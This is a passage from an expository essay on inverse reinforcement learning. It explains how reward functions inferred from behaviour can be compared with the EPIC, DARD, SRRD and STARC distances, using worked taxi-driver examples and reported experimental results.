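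The most practical reply is to assume something about human psychology. The standard noisy models assume that people take better actions more often, which rules out the driver who gets everything wrong. But many human errors are systematic. If a driver takes the toll road every day because she has forgotten that the back road reopened, a noisy model will treat her mistake as a preference, and more data will strengthen that inference. Other researchers have modelled particular errors. Skalse describes work by Evans and colleagues on people who discount the future roughly hyperbolically, with a steep preference for the immediate present. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself from data but ran into serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann welcome better psychology, which narrows the set of candidates. None of this work contradicts their claim that some assumption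 about what counts as a mistake has to come from outside the behaviour.

Another reply is to use evidence other than behaviour. In an example from the same paper, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. In this situation the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, reading her code would show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she was trying to win or lose. This adds information that her action lacks, but only if the variable that looks like "probability of winning" really represents that. For a human brain, someone would first have to work out which activity represents what.

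Asking Alice, or watching her when she already knows Bob's hand, would be simpler. Most people would find either test convincing, and I think they would usually be right, but both depend on assumptions of the disputed kind. Asking her depends on her being honest and understanding herself, while watching her depends on her pursuing her goal competently when the facts are plain. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's motives, and conclude that they must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. A researcher can try to write those assumptions down, which makes the problem look less hopeless in practice.

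### Attitude to risk

The demonstrator's attitude to risk is another unknown. As Skalse notes, most work on IRL assumes that demonstrators are risk-neutral, although people often are not. Suppose the toll road costs a driver 5 for certain. The back road costs 3.8 on most days, but one day in ten it floods and the trip costs 12. A risk-neutral driver would take the back road, because its average cost is 4.62, but this driver takes the toll road.

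A researcher who assumes risk neutrality and trusts the other costs must conclude that a flooded trip costs the driver more than 15.8, say 16. But it may cost her 12, as expected, if she dislikes large losses disproportionately. If she judges each trip by the square of its cost, for example, the toll road scores 25 and the back road averages 27.4, so the toll road is better. Her daily choice of the toll road fits both accounts. The accounts predict different choices on a day when the back road is sure to flood, the toll road is closed and the only other route costs 14. She would take the other route if a flooded trip costs her 16, but drive through the water if it costs her 12.

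Like the taste for variety, this way of judging trips can be written as a reward for single steps only if the state records the past, in this case the cost so far. If two drivers have the same costs but different attitudes to risk, a researcher who fits an ordinary reward function to their behaviour will therefore report that their costs differ. We also can't tell from a driver's behaviour whether her caution is part of her objective or a planning error.

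### Comparing sets instead of single estimates

Comparing a single estimate for each demonstrator is safe only if the noisy model is correct, the data are plentiful, and the comparison concerns the environment in which both demonstrators acted. Each demonstrator's set of candidates then has diameter 0, so it doesn't matter which candidate the method returns. Otherwise, the comparison should cover every candidate that the data allow for each demonstrator.

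If two perfectly optimal drivers both use the back road, Ng and Russell's method will return the same reward function for both, and the distance between the two estimates will be zero. Yet one driver may find the toll road slightly worse and the other may find it unbearable. The smallest distance between a candidate reward function for one driver and a candidate for the other is 0, but the largest may be considerable once there are other roads to rank, so the data are compatible with agreement but don't establish it. If a third driver always takes the toll road, the only candidates she shares with the other two are those that make both roads equally good. Unless all three drivers are indifferent, her objective differs from that of at least one of the others. A large minimum distance is evidence that two objectives differ, and a small maximum distance is evidence that they agree.

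Bayesian methods allow a finer comparison because they give a probability distribution over reward functions for each demonstrator. The researcher draws one reward function from each distribution, measures the distance between them and repeats this many times. The baseline is the average distance between pairs of draws for the same demonstrator. If draws for different drivers are 0.4 apart on average, and so are draws for the same driver, the data show no difference between the drivers. They don't show that the drivers agree either, because both distributions match the researcher's prior wherever neither driver's demonstrations provide evidence.

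Sets and distributions both depend on the behavioural model, so the researcher should use the same model for both demonstrators, then repeat the comparison with alternative models. In Ziebart and colleagues' three-route example, fitting the route-based model to one driver and the action-based model to another would make two people who drive identically appear to have different objectives.

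## Two distances that need no trained policy: EPIC and DARD

A distance between objectives should be zero for two reward functions that differ only by scaling and potential shaping. It therefore has to be a pseudometric, which can be zero between different objects, whereas a metric is zero only between identical ones. A pseudometric gives each pair of objects a nonnegative number d(A, B) such that d(A, A) = 0, d(A, B) = d(B, A), and d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C). The difference in altitude between towns is one example, since two different towns can lie at the same height.

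The third condition, the triangle inequality, can save a lot of work when a person has to judge every value of the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a stand-in once that is close to the true reward, say within 0.05. A learned reward that is 0.20 from the stand-in must then be between 0.15 and 0.25 from the true reward, and finding this range takes no further human judgements.

They believed their own pseudometric, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), was the first method to evaluate reward functions quantitatively without training a policy. EPIC first canonicalises the rewards to remove shaping, then measures a correlation to remove scale.

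### Removing the shaping

Canonicalisation replaces the reward of each transition, from state s by action a to state s′, with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states drawn independently from the same distribution, A is an action drawn from its own distribution, and E is the average over these draws. E[R(s, A, S′)] is therefore the average reward for taking a random action in state s and landing in a random state, whether or not the environment allows that move.

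To see what each term does, add shaping with a potential Φ whose average over states is m. The four terms change as follows.

- The reward itself gains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- The second term gains γ²m − γΦ(s′), which cancels the potential of the next state.
- The third term gains Φ(s) − γm, which cancels the potential of the present state.
- The fourth term gains γm − γ²m, which cancels the averages left over from the second and third.

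The changes add up to zero, so every shaped version of a reward function has the same canonical form. A constant c added to every reward also disappears, because c + γc − c − γc = 0.

This calculation uses the reward function and the chosen distributions but not the environment's transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues intended this, since a move that is impossible in the demonstrator's environment may be possible in another. They recommend spreading the distributions widely so that an error in one reward has little effect on the others after correction. If a learned reward is wrong by 1 on a single transition, the correction to any other reward changes by at most (1 + γp)qp′, where p, q and p′ are the weights of that transition's state, action and next state. With 100 states and 4 actions, all equally weighted, this limit is about 0.0025.

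### Removing the scale

The second step compares the two canonical reward functions over a coverage distribution, a set of transitions with weights. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between them, the Pearson distance is

D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

D is 0 when the canonical rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, 1 when they are exact opposites and about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated. Multiplying either reward function by a positive number leaves ρ unchanged. When both sets of canonical rewards are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, D is half the root-mean-square difference between them, so it satisfies the triangle inequality.

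Suppose a driver works from two taxi ranks, x and y, and every hour either stays where she is or moves to the other. The discount factor is 0.5, the four possible moves have equal weight, and her reward depends only on the move. She gets 1 for ending the hour at y and 0 for ending it at x. Shaping with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2 changes the numbers considerably:

| Move | Reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
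|---|---|---|---|
| x to x | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x to y | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| y to x | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| y to y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The shaped reward for moving from x to y is 2. The shaped rewards for leaving x average 1, those for leaving y average −1, and all four average 0, so the canonicalised reward is 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, as in the table. Without canonicalisation, the two columns of rewards have a correlation of 0.71 and a Pearson distance of 0.38. Their EPIC distance, which is computed after canonicalisation, is 0.

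A second driver gets 1 for ending the hour at x instead. Her canonical rewards are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which are the first driver's with the signs reversed, so the EPIC distance between the two is 1. A third driver gets 1 for changing ranks. Like the first driver, she prefers to leave x, but she also prefers to leave y, where the first driver would rather stay. The correlation between their canonical rewards is 0, so the distance is 0.71. A distance this high on a scale from 0 to 1 means only that the two objectives are unrelated.

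### What a small distance guarantees

The main theorem about EPIC concerns a machine that behaves optimally for reward function B when A is the one that matters. Its regret, measured by A, is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D(A, B) / (1 − γ)

where D(A, B) is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of A's rewards. K depends on the coverage distribution. It has to be large enough that K times the weight of any transition is at least the probability that an optimal policy for A or B makes that transition at any given time. If an optimal policy is certain to take the back road on its first step, and the back road has 1% of the weight, K must be at least 100. If the back road has no weight at all, no K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply. Equal weights on all transitions always work, with K no larger than the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 10 states and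 4 actions, that is 400.

Gleave and colleagues recommend covering every plausible transition and leaving out impossible ones, because putting weight on impossible transitions raises K for the possible ones. They also prove a version for continuous states. It assumes that rewards change smoothly and replaces K with a measure of how far the coverage distribution is from the transitions the optimal policies make.

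The bound is very loose. In the example of the two ranks, K = 4 is enough. If we measure the size of the first driver's rewards by their root mean square, about 0.71, the bound is roughly 90 times the EPIC distance. No policy can lose more than 2 in this example, so the theorem is informative only for distances below about 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Gleave and colleagues used in their experiments, the factor 16/(1 − γ) alone is 1,600. The theorem is more useful for showing that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, including in environments where nobody has tested the reward. It also holds with A and B exchanged, so if two demonstrators' reward functions are close enough, a machine that serves one of them well will also serve the other well.

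A large distance implies much less. Suppose the next state is random whatever the agent does. Every policy then earns the same and regret is always zero, even between opposite reward functions. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in arbitrary environments. (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues later set a stricter test based on regret, which EPIC fails.)

### Tests against a known reward

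The simplest tests used reward functions that Gleave and colleagues wrote by hand for the three-by-three grid. One pair, Sparse and Dense, has an EPIC distance of 0 because Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, though the two look quite different. The other pair, Path and Cliff, has a distance of 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. As mentioned earlier, these two have the same optimal policy until moves become unreliable.

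They also compared EPIC with two simpler distances: the Pearson distance between episode returns, and a search for the smallest difference that rescaling and shaping can achieve. In PointMass, where an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach its centre, a sparse reward and its shaped version should be at distance 0. EPIC gave less than 0.001, the return-based distance 0.56 and the search 0.58. The return-based distance is too high because shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from each episode's return, and episodes start in different places. The search fails because it uses gradient descent, which often stops short of the closest match.

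A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in PointMass in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023. Training policies on the five reward functions took over four hours. But in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71 between any reward for running and any reward for backflips, whether or not they favoured the same direction. The return-based distance was smaller when they did.

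The most informative test used PointMaze, the maze in which two rewards learned by adversarial IRL came with good policies but failed when Gleave and colleagues trained new policies on them. They measured each learned reward's distance from the true one under three coverage distributions: the moves of an agent acting at random, those of an expert, and those of an agent that switched between the two with 5% probability at each step. They then trained policies from scratch on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored the policies by the true reward.

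| Reward used for training | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
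| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separates the two learned rewards that work from the two that don't, in both mazes and under all three coverage distributions. It is less clear that the exact distance matters. The reward learned from preferences is about twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward is, yet in the changed maze it produced better policies than either of them. Adversarial IRL with states and actions has more than twice the distance of Mirage under the mixture, but their returns are almost the same. Gleave and colleagues also tracked the rewards during training and found that distance and regret rose and fell together, which is better evidence of a graded relationship than comparing four finished rewards.

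Mirage is a reward function designed to defeat these methods. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. That spot is far from the starting point, on the other side of the wall. An agent moving at random rarely reaches it, and an expert heading for the goal has no reason to go there. So Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards under random coverage, and practically identical to it under expert coverage. Under the mixture of the two, the distance rises to 0.397, because the expert moves take the agent around the wall and the random ones make it stray from the goal.

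As Gleave and colleagues note, any method that treats the reward function as a black box, including training a policy, can only detect faults on the transitions it visits. Training has one advantage, though. A learning agent seeks high rewards, so it tends to find transitions that the function rewards too highly, and the policies trained on Mirage did very badly. A fixed coverage distribution reveals these faults only if someone has thought to include the transitions where they occur. Expert demonstrations are a particularly poor choice for finding them, although they are often the only data a researcher has.

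EPIC was tested with four deliberately odd coverage distributions to see how bad a choice it can tolerate. When a random agent was confined to a small square that excluded the goal, the regression reward, which was the closest of the four learned rewards to the true reward under normal coverage, had a distance of 0.705, almost the same as adversarial IRL with states only (0.713). With a policy that always went to the corner opposite the goal, the two adversarial rewards swapped ranks. The order did not change under the other two distributions, which included physically impossible moves. Mirage was within 0.05 of the true reward under all four.

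Each of these tests had a true reward for comparison, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Without a true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward functions learned by different methods or from different data, and trusting larger groups more because several methods reached a similar result. I would be cautious about this, because if all the methods treat a driver's forgetfulness as a preference for the toll road, they will agree with one another and still be wrong.

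### The problem of impossible transitions

EPIC needs the reward for moving from any state to any other, including moves that can't happen. This is harmless for a hand-written reward function, but a neural network has learned rewards only for the transitions in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The network will output some number for this event, but nothing in the data ties that number to what anyone wants.

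The effect can be large even in a tiny example. Suppose a new one-way system stops the taxi driver getting from rank y back to rank x. A learned reward function matches her true one on the three remaining moves but gives 10 instead of 0 for the impossible move. The difference can't affect any policy. Yet if we weight the two ranks equally when canonicalising, and compare only the three possible moves, the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards is 0.62. This happens because the 10 raises the average reward for leaving y, which changes the canonical rewards of possible moves.

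Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps the Pearson distance and changes the canonicalisation to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ and S″ are now states that can follow s and s′, respectively, after a random action. Both come from a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Shaping still cancels because the potential of s′ disappears between the first two terms, the potential of s disappears between the first and third, and the last term removes the potentials of S′ and S″.

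The last term can still include impossible moves, because it pairs S′ with S″, a state that follows s′ but may not follow S′. In the taxi example, suppose a random action from x leads to either rank equally often. When the driver stays at x, S′ may be y while S″ is x, so the stray 10 still enters the canonical reward of that move, but of no other. The DARD distance is 0.15, much lower than 0.62 but not zero. Wulfe and colleagues argue that such pairs are close to moves that can happen, and that learned rewards are not very sensitive to such small departures from possible moves.

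They tested both distances in two simulations. In Bouncing Balls, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target. One of the reward functions was equivalent to the true one on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. Two others came from regression on a shaped version of the true reward. The first used real transitions, and the second used actions and next states shuffled at random, so that its training data resembled the moves EPIC needs. The last came from preference comparisons. These are the distances from the true reward under random coverage, together with the returns of policies trained on each reward:

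| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible moves | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression, real transitions | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Regression, shuffled transitions | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
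| Preference comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards are the strongest evidence for DARD. They lead to equally good policies in Bouncing Balls, but their EPIC distances are 0.690 and 0.014. The main difference between the rewards is whether the network was trained on shuffled transitions. In Reacher, EPIC also ranks the preference reward slightly above the ordinary regression reward, although the preference reward's policies earned less than half as much. DARD ranks the two correctly, but the sizes of its distances are less informative, since the distance rises only from 0.050 to 0.064 as return falls from 82.3 to 32.8.

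Wulfe and colleagues chose test conditions that suit DARD. In Bouncing Balls they gave the network inputs they expected to be unreliable on impossible transitions, such as squared distances between positions before and after a move. In Reacher they lengthened the time between steps so that neighbouring transitions would have clearly different rewards. DARD did badly in PointMaze, where steps are short and rewards change gradually. The DARD distance between a regression reward and the true reward was 0.195 under random coverage and 0.480 under expert coverage, compared with 0.015 and 0.034 for EPIC. DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, and if they all have nearly the same reward, most of what remains is noise. Making the steps five times longer reduced the DARD distances to 0.016 and 0.048.

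### The cost of relying on a transition model

DARD requires a transition model, and Wulfe and colleagues worked out what happens when that model is wrong. If two reward functions differ only by scaling and shaping on all transitions, possible or not, the distance is 0 however bad the model is. If they differ only on impossible transitions, a model that predicts such transitions can make them look different even though they are equivalent in practice. The most worrying case is when an error in the model makes the distance miss a real difference. For example, a traffic model trained on data with hardly any collisions may never predict one. Two reward functions that disagree only about collisions may then seem the same, unless the researcher compares them on transitions that include some collisions.

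In the experiments, replacing the accurate model with a learned one usually made little difference. For the regression reward in Bouncing Balls, the distance went from 0.028 to 0.029. But with expert coverage in Reacher, it fell from 0.184 to 0.143. An expert keeps the arm very close to the target, where a small error determines whether the arm counts as having reached it. The learned model predicted movements that were too large, which put the arm clearly outside the target. Rewards are easier to predict there, so the learned reward looked better than it was.

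The two distances also differ in which reward functions they treat as the same objective. In Bouncing Balls, the reward with noise on impossible moves is at distance 0 under DARD and 0.642 under EPIC. Both results are defensible, because the noise matters only if the environment changes so that some of those moves become possible. EPIC is suited to comparing what two demonstrators want in general, provided that their reward functions are reliable on every transition, which reward functions inferred from demonstrations rarely are. DARD is suited to the narrower question of whether their objectives differ in the environment where they acted. Even there, DARD is stricter than necessary, because it can assign a nonzero distance to two reward functions that differ only by redistribution over next states and therefore rank all policies the same way.

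### When most transitions are missing

Both methods require the researcher to be able to look up the reward of any transition they need, but sometimes only a list of recorded transitions and their rewards is available. A ten-by-ten grid with four actions has 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square will make fewer than 400 of them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that EPIC then fails to remove some of the shaping. The usual approximation adds up the available rewards but divides by the expected number of transitions, so missing transitions count as zeros.

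They demonstrated the effect with eight states and a reward of 1 for every move, to which they added random shaping 1,000 times. Canonicalisation should give the same result each time. With every transition available, the standard deviation of one canonical reward was 0. It rose to 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and to 7.36 with about 77% missing.

Their remedy is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which again changes only the canonicalisation:

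C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

In the data, S₁ follows s′ and S₂ follows s. S₃ covers all the states where recorded transitions start, and S₄ covers the states that follow them. S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂. The first three averages remove the potentials of s and s′ but leave those of S₁ to S₄, because these groups of states are no longer the same. The last four terms each cancel one of these remaining potentials. They also introduce the potentials of S₅ and S₆, which cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Most of the terms use transitions that follow the pattern of the data, so fewer of the required rewards are missing.

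Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on how much shaping can remain after canonicalisation, relative to the largest possible size of a canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the limit is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The proof assumes that the two reward samples contain the same transitions and that the only transitions missing from them are those that don't follow the pattern of the data. The limits are for the worst case, so they don't show that SRRD has the smallest error in any particular case. In simulations on a 20-by-20 grid, SRRD came closest to the correct distance of 0 between a reward function and its shaped version. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did hardly better than a correlation without canonicalisation.

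Their last experiment tested whether reward distances can tell demonstrators apart. They recorded several agents with different policies and inferred many reward functions from separate batches of each agent's behaviour. They then tried to identify the agent behind a new reward function from the labels of that function's nearest neighbours. They did this in seven settings, from grids to the game StarCraft II and hospital records, with three IRL methods and one set of rewards specified directly. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24. They did not test the STARC distances, which need much more computation because they require value functions.

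The gains varied widely. In a simulated drone battle, one IRL method gave an accuracy of 52.5% with plain correlation, 63.7% with EPIC, 65.1% with DARD and 78.3% with SRRD. For maximum-entropy rewards in StarCraft II, all four accuracies were between 72.3% and 74.8%. High accuracy shows that reward functions inferred from the same agent resemble one another, but the resemblance may not come from what the agent wants. If an agent visits the same places in every batch, the IRL method gets similar data each time and will make similar errors.

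## A distance that bounds regret from both sides: STARC

EPIC and DARD remove shaping and scale before they compare two reward functions, but not redistribution over next states. Both can therefore assign a nonzero distance to reward functions that rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that removes all three harmless changes. They also wanted a small distance to rule out a large regret, and a large distance to mean that a large regret is possible.

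### The three steps

For a given environment and discount factor, a STARC distance takes three steps.

1. Canonicalise both reward functions, so that any two that differ only by shaping and redistribution become identical. The calculation has to be linear, and it may change a reward function only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide each canonical reward function by its size, which removes scale. Any norm will do as the measure of size, such as the sum of the absolute values (L1) or the square root of the sum of squares (L2). A canonical reward of zero everywhere stays as it is.
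3. Measure how far apart the two results are, again with any norm, or with a measure that matches a norm up to constant factors, such as the angle between them.

The simplest way to carry out the first step is value-adjusted levelling (VAL):

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

S′ is the state that follows s after action a in the environment, and E averages over the possible next states. V(s) is the expected return from s of an agent that follows some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Because the formula averages over next states, its result is the same for every s′, which removes redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to the reward, but it also lowers V(s) by Φ(s) and V(S′) by Φ(S′), and these changes cancel in the formula.

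The driver at the taxi rank has two reward functions. The first gives 2 for the airport and 0 for the town centre, and the second gives 1 for either. Accepting a passenger is worth 1 on average under both and going home is worth 1.5, so an agent that chooses at random expects 1.25. The canonical rewards are −0.25 for accepting and 0.25 for going home under both functions, so the distance is 0. When the trade fair raises the chance of the airport to 90%, accepting is worth 1.8 under the first function and still 1 under the second. The canonical rewards become 0.15 and −0.15 under the first and stay at −0.25 and 0.25 under the second. After rescaling, these are exact opposites, so the distance rises from 0 to its maximum.

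A researcher can compute VAL without knowing the environment's transition probabilities by running the fixed policy, estimating V from the rewards it collects, and averaging over sampled next states. In a large or continuous environment, a neural network can estimate V, as long as the policy doesn't change during training. VAL also doesn't use the rewards for impossible moves. In the previous section's one-way system, a learned reward function gave 10 for an impossible move. Its distance from the true reward was 0.62 under EPIC and 0.15 under DARD, but it is 0 with VAL.

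Another option is to choose the equivalent reward function with the smallest L2 norm. There is always exactly one, and using it gives tighter bounds on regret, but finding it takes so much computation that Skalse and colleagues left this option out of their experiments.

A distance that falls between the two extremes requires at least three options. Suppose the driver at the junction treats each road home as a single action. The back road is worth −3.8 and the toll road −5, while the coast road is worth −6 under one reward function and −60 under another. After canonicalisation and rescaling, the rewards for the back, toll and coast roads are 0.73, −0.04 and −0.68 under the first function, and 0.42, 0.39 and −0.82 under the second. The L2 distance between them is 0.55. Halving it gives a scale from 0 to 1, on which the two functions are 0.28 apart even though they rank the roads in the same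 order.

### Soundness and completeness

Suppose a machine uses reward function R₂ when R₁ is the one that matters. It will be willing to swap policy π₁ for policy π₂ whenever R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. The swap costs J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), the difference between the two policies' expected returns under R₁. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that every such swap, for every pair of reward functions, satisfies

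J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (best J₁ − worst J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The bracket is the gap between the best and the worst policy under R₁, so the bound limits the loss as a share of that gap. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, at least one swap causes a loss of at least L × (best J₁ − worst J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). Completeness also requires the distance between two reward functions to be 0 if all policies are equally good under each of them. A small distance is therefore sufficient for low worst-case regret if the distance is sound, and necessary if it is complete.

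The coast road shows why the definition covers all swaps and not only the choice of a best policy. Both reward functions rank the back road highest, so optimising either one loses no return under the other. But a driver who takes the back road 97.8% of the time and the coast road otherwise has an expected return of −3.85 under the first function and −5.04 under the second. A machine guided by the second function would move her to the toll road, which is worth −5 under both, because that is a slight improvement under the second. Under the first function, the move lowers her expected return by 1.15, just over half of the 2.2 difference between the best and worst roads. Training that stops before it reaches the optimum can end with a swap like this one.

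Two theorems establish that every STARC distance is sound and complete. The soundness proof starts with two rescaled reward functions that differ by at most δ on every transition. The returns of any policy under the two functions then differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which is δ/(1 − γ). If one policy is at least as good as another under the first function, it can therefore be worse under the second by at most twice that amount. The last step undoes the rescaling. It works because the gap in return between the best and worst policies is a norm on canonical reward functions, so any other norm on them is at most a constant times this gap.

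The proof of completeness uses the fact that a policy's expected return is linear in the list of how often it makes each transition. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. If two reward functions have different directions, it is possible to switch from some policy to another that has the same return under the second function but a lower return under the first. The wider the angle between the directions, the larger the drop in return.

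A third result is that any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors, so whenever one approaches zero, the other does too. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, then L₁d₁ is at most the worst-case share of value lost, which is at most U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most (U₂/L₁)d₂. Since both distances have both properties, swapping them bounds d₂ by a constant multiple of d₁.

### A regret bound that isn't enough

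Gleave and colleagues proved a regret bound for EPIC, and Skalse and colleagues extended it from optimal policies to all swaps. Skalse and colleagues also proved that EPIC is unsound in every environment. The bound and the unsoundness are compatible because they scale regret differently. EPIC's bound is proportional to the size of the rewards, while soundness requires a bound proportional to the gap in return between the best and worst policies, which can be tiny even when the rewards are huge.

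Suppose a driver who accepts a passenger is equally likely to get a trip to the airport, which pays 1,000, or a trip to the town centre, which costs her 997. Going home is worth 1. Accepting is worth 1.5 on average, so she should accept. If the trip to the town centre costs 999 instead, accepting is worth only 0.5 and she should go home. The two reward functions differ by 2 in a single entry. Their STARC distance is 1, but their EPIC distance, with equal weight on all transitions, is below 0.001. A driver who follows the wrong one loses 0.5, the full difference between her best and worst choices. EPIC's bound still holds because it scales with the size of the rewards, which is about 1,000 here.

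Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be measured relative to what the agent could have gained, because its absolute size depends on the scale of the rewards. This is convincing for a fixed environment, but EPIC was built to work without reference to any environment. In the example, if the chance of an airport trip rises from 50% to 51%, accepting is optimal under both reward functions. The functions lead to different choices only in a narrow range of environments, so a small distance between them is fair.

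EPIC is not complete either, because it can be positive between reward functions that rank policies the same way in every environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* reports that, in a single environment, redistribution alone can produce two reward functions whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. Since redistribution doesn't affect the demonstrator's choices, no amount of behaviour could narrow the candidates to reward functions that are a small EPIC distance apart.

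One objection to DARD is that Wulfe and colleagues gave no regret bound for it. Another is that its canonical form is generally not a shaped version of the original reward function, so it is unclear whether the two rank policies in the same order. Canonicalising twice can also give a different result from canonicalising once. Finally, Skalse and colleagues prove that DARD is incomplete in some environments, because rewards for impossible moves can still enter its last term.

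### Tests in random environments

To see whether the theory makes a practical difference, Skalse and colleagues compared 223 pseudometrics. Most combined a canonicalisation method (or none), a norm for rescaling (or none) and a norm for the final distance. They generated 192 environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In each, they drew 16 pairs of random reward functions, moved from the first to the second in 16 steps, and compared the first with the function at each step, giving 49,152 comparisons. Without the intermediate steps, nearly all the pairs would have been unrelated. For each comparison, they computed the regret of optimising either function when the other was the true one, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, and averaged the two regrets.

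The table shows how well the distances correlated with this regret. The first column of figures uses the L2 norm for both rescaling and distance, as EPIC and DARD do. The other columns give results for the best and worst choices of norms, excluding versions that skip the rescaling.

| Canonicalisation | L2 for both | Best norms | Worst norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
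| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

Only the last row contains STARC distances. With L2 for both steps, VAL is clearly ahead, and with L1 for both, its correlation reaches 0.873. It beats EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. But the highest correlation, 0.876, comes from a version that removes only shaping, and DARD's canonicalisation reaches 0.861 with a different choice of norms. Some of these norms weight each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions drop out and unlikely ones count for little. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this has much the same effect as removing redistribution. VAL's most obvious advantage is that a poor choice of norm does less harm. Without the rescaling, however, every version does badly, and VAL's correlation falls to 0.171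 or less.

The conditions probably favoured VAL. Each possible next state had its own random reward, so there was a lot of redistribution to remove. If rewards depended only on the state and action, there would be none to remove, and VAL's advantage over EPIC might shrink. The regret in this test also covers only optimal policies, whereas the theorems cover every swap, so the correlations don't test the full guarantee.

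### Two equivalent rewards at a distance of 0.9

The second experiment used Reacher, the simulated robot arm also used to test DARD. Its states and actions are continuous, so Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. They compared the true reward with four others, using VAL with a random policy and the L2 norm for both steps. They didn't halve the result, so distances range from 0 to 2, and unrelated reward functions should be about 1.41 apart.

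| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | What theory leads us to expect |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.897 | 0 |
| A reward with a second, less important target | 1.257 | fairly small |
| A random reward | 1.378 | about 1.41 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 1.706 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their sizes are badly off. Skalse and colleagues think this happens because the calculation adds up absolute differences, so errors in the estimates can't cancel and noise makes identical functions look different. This explains the first row but not the last, where the estimate is too low. A fuller explanation is that independent noise makes any two reward functions look closer to unrelated. Converted to correlations, the estimates in those two rows are 0.60 and −0.46, while the true values are 1 and −1.

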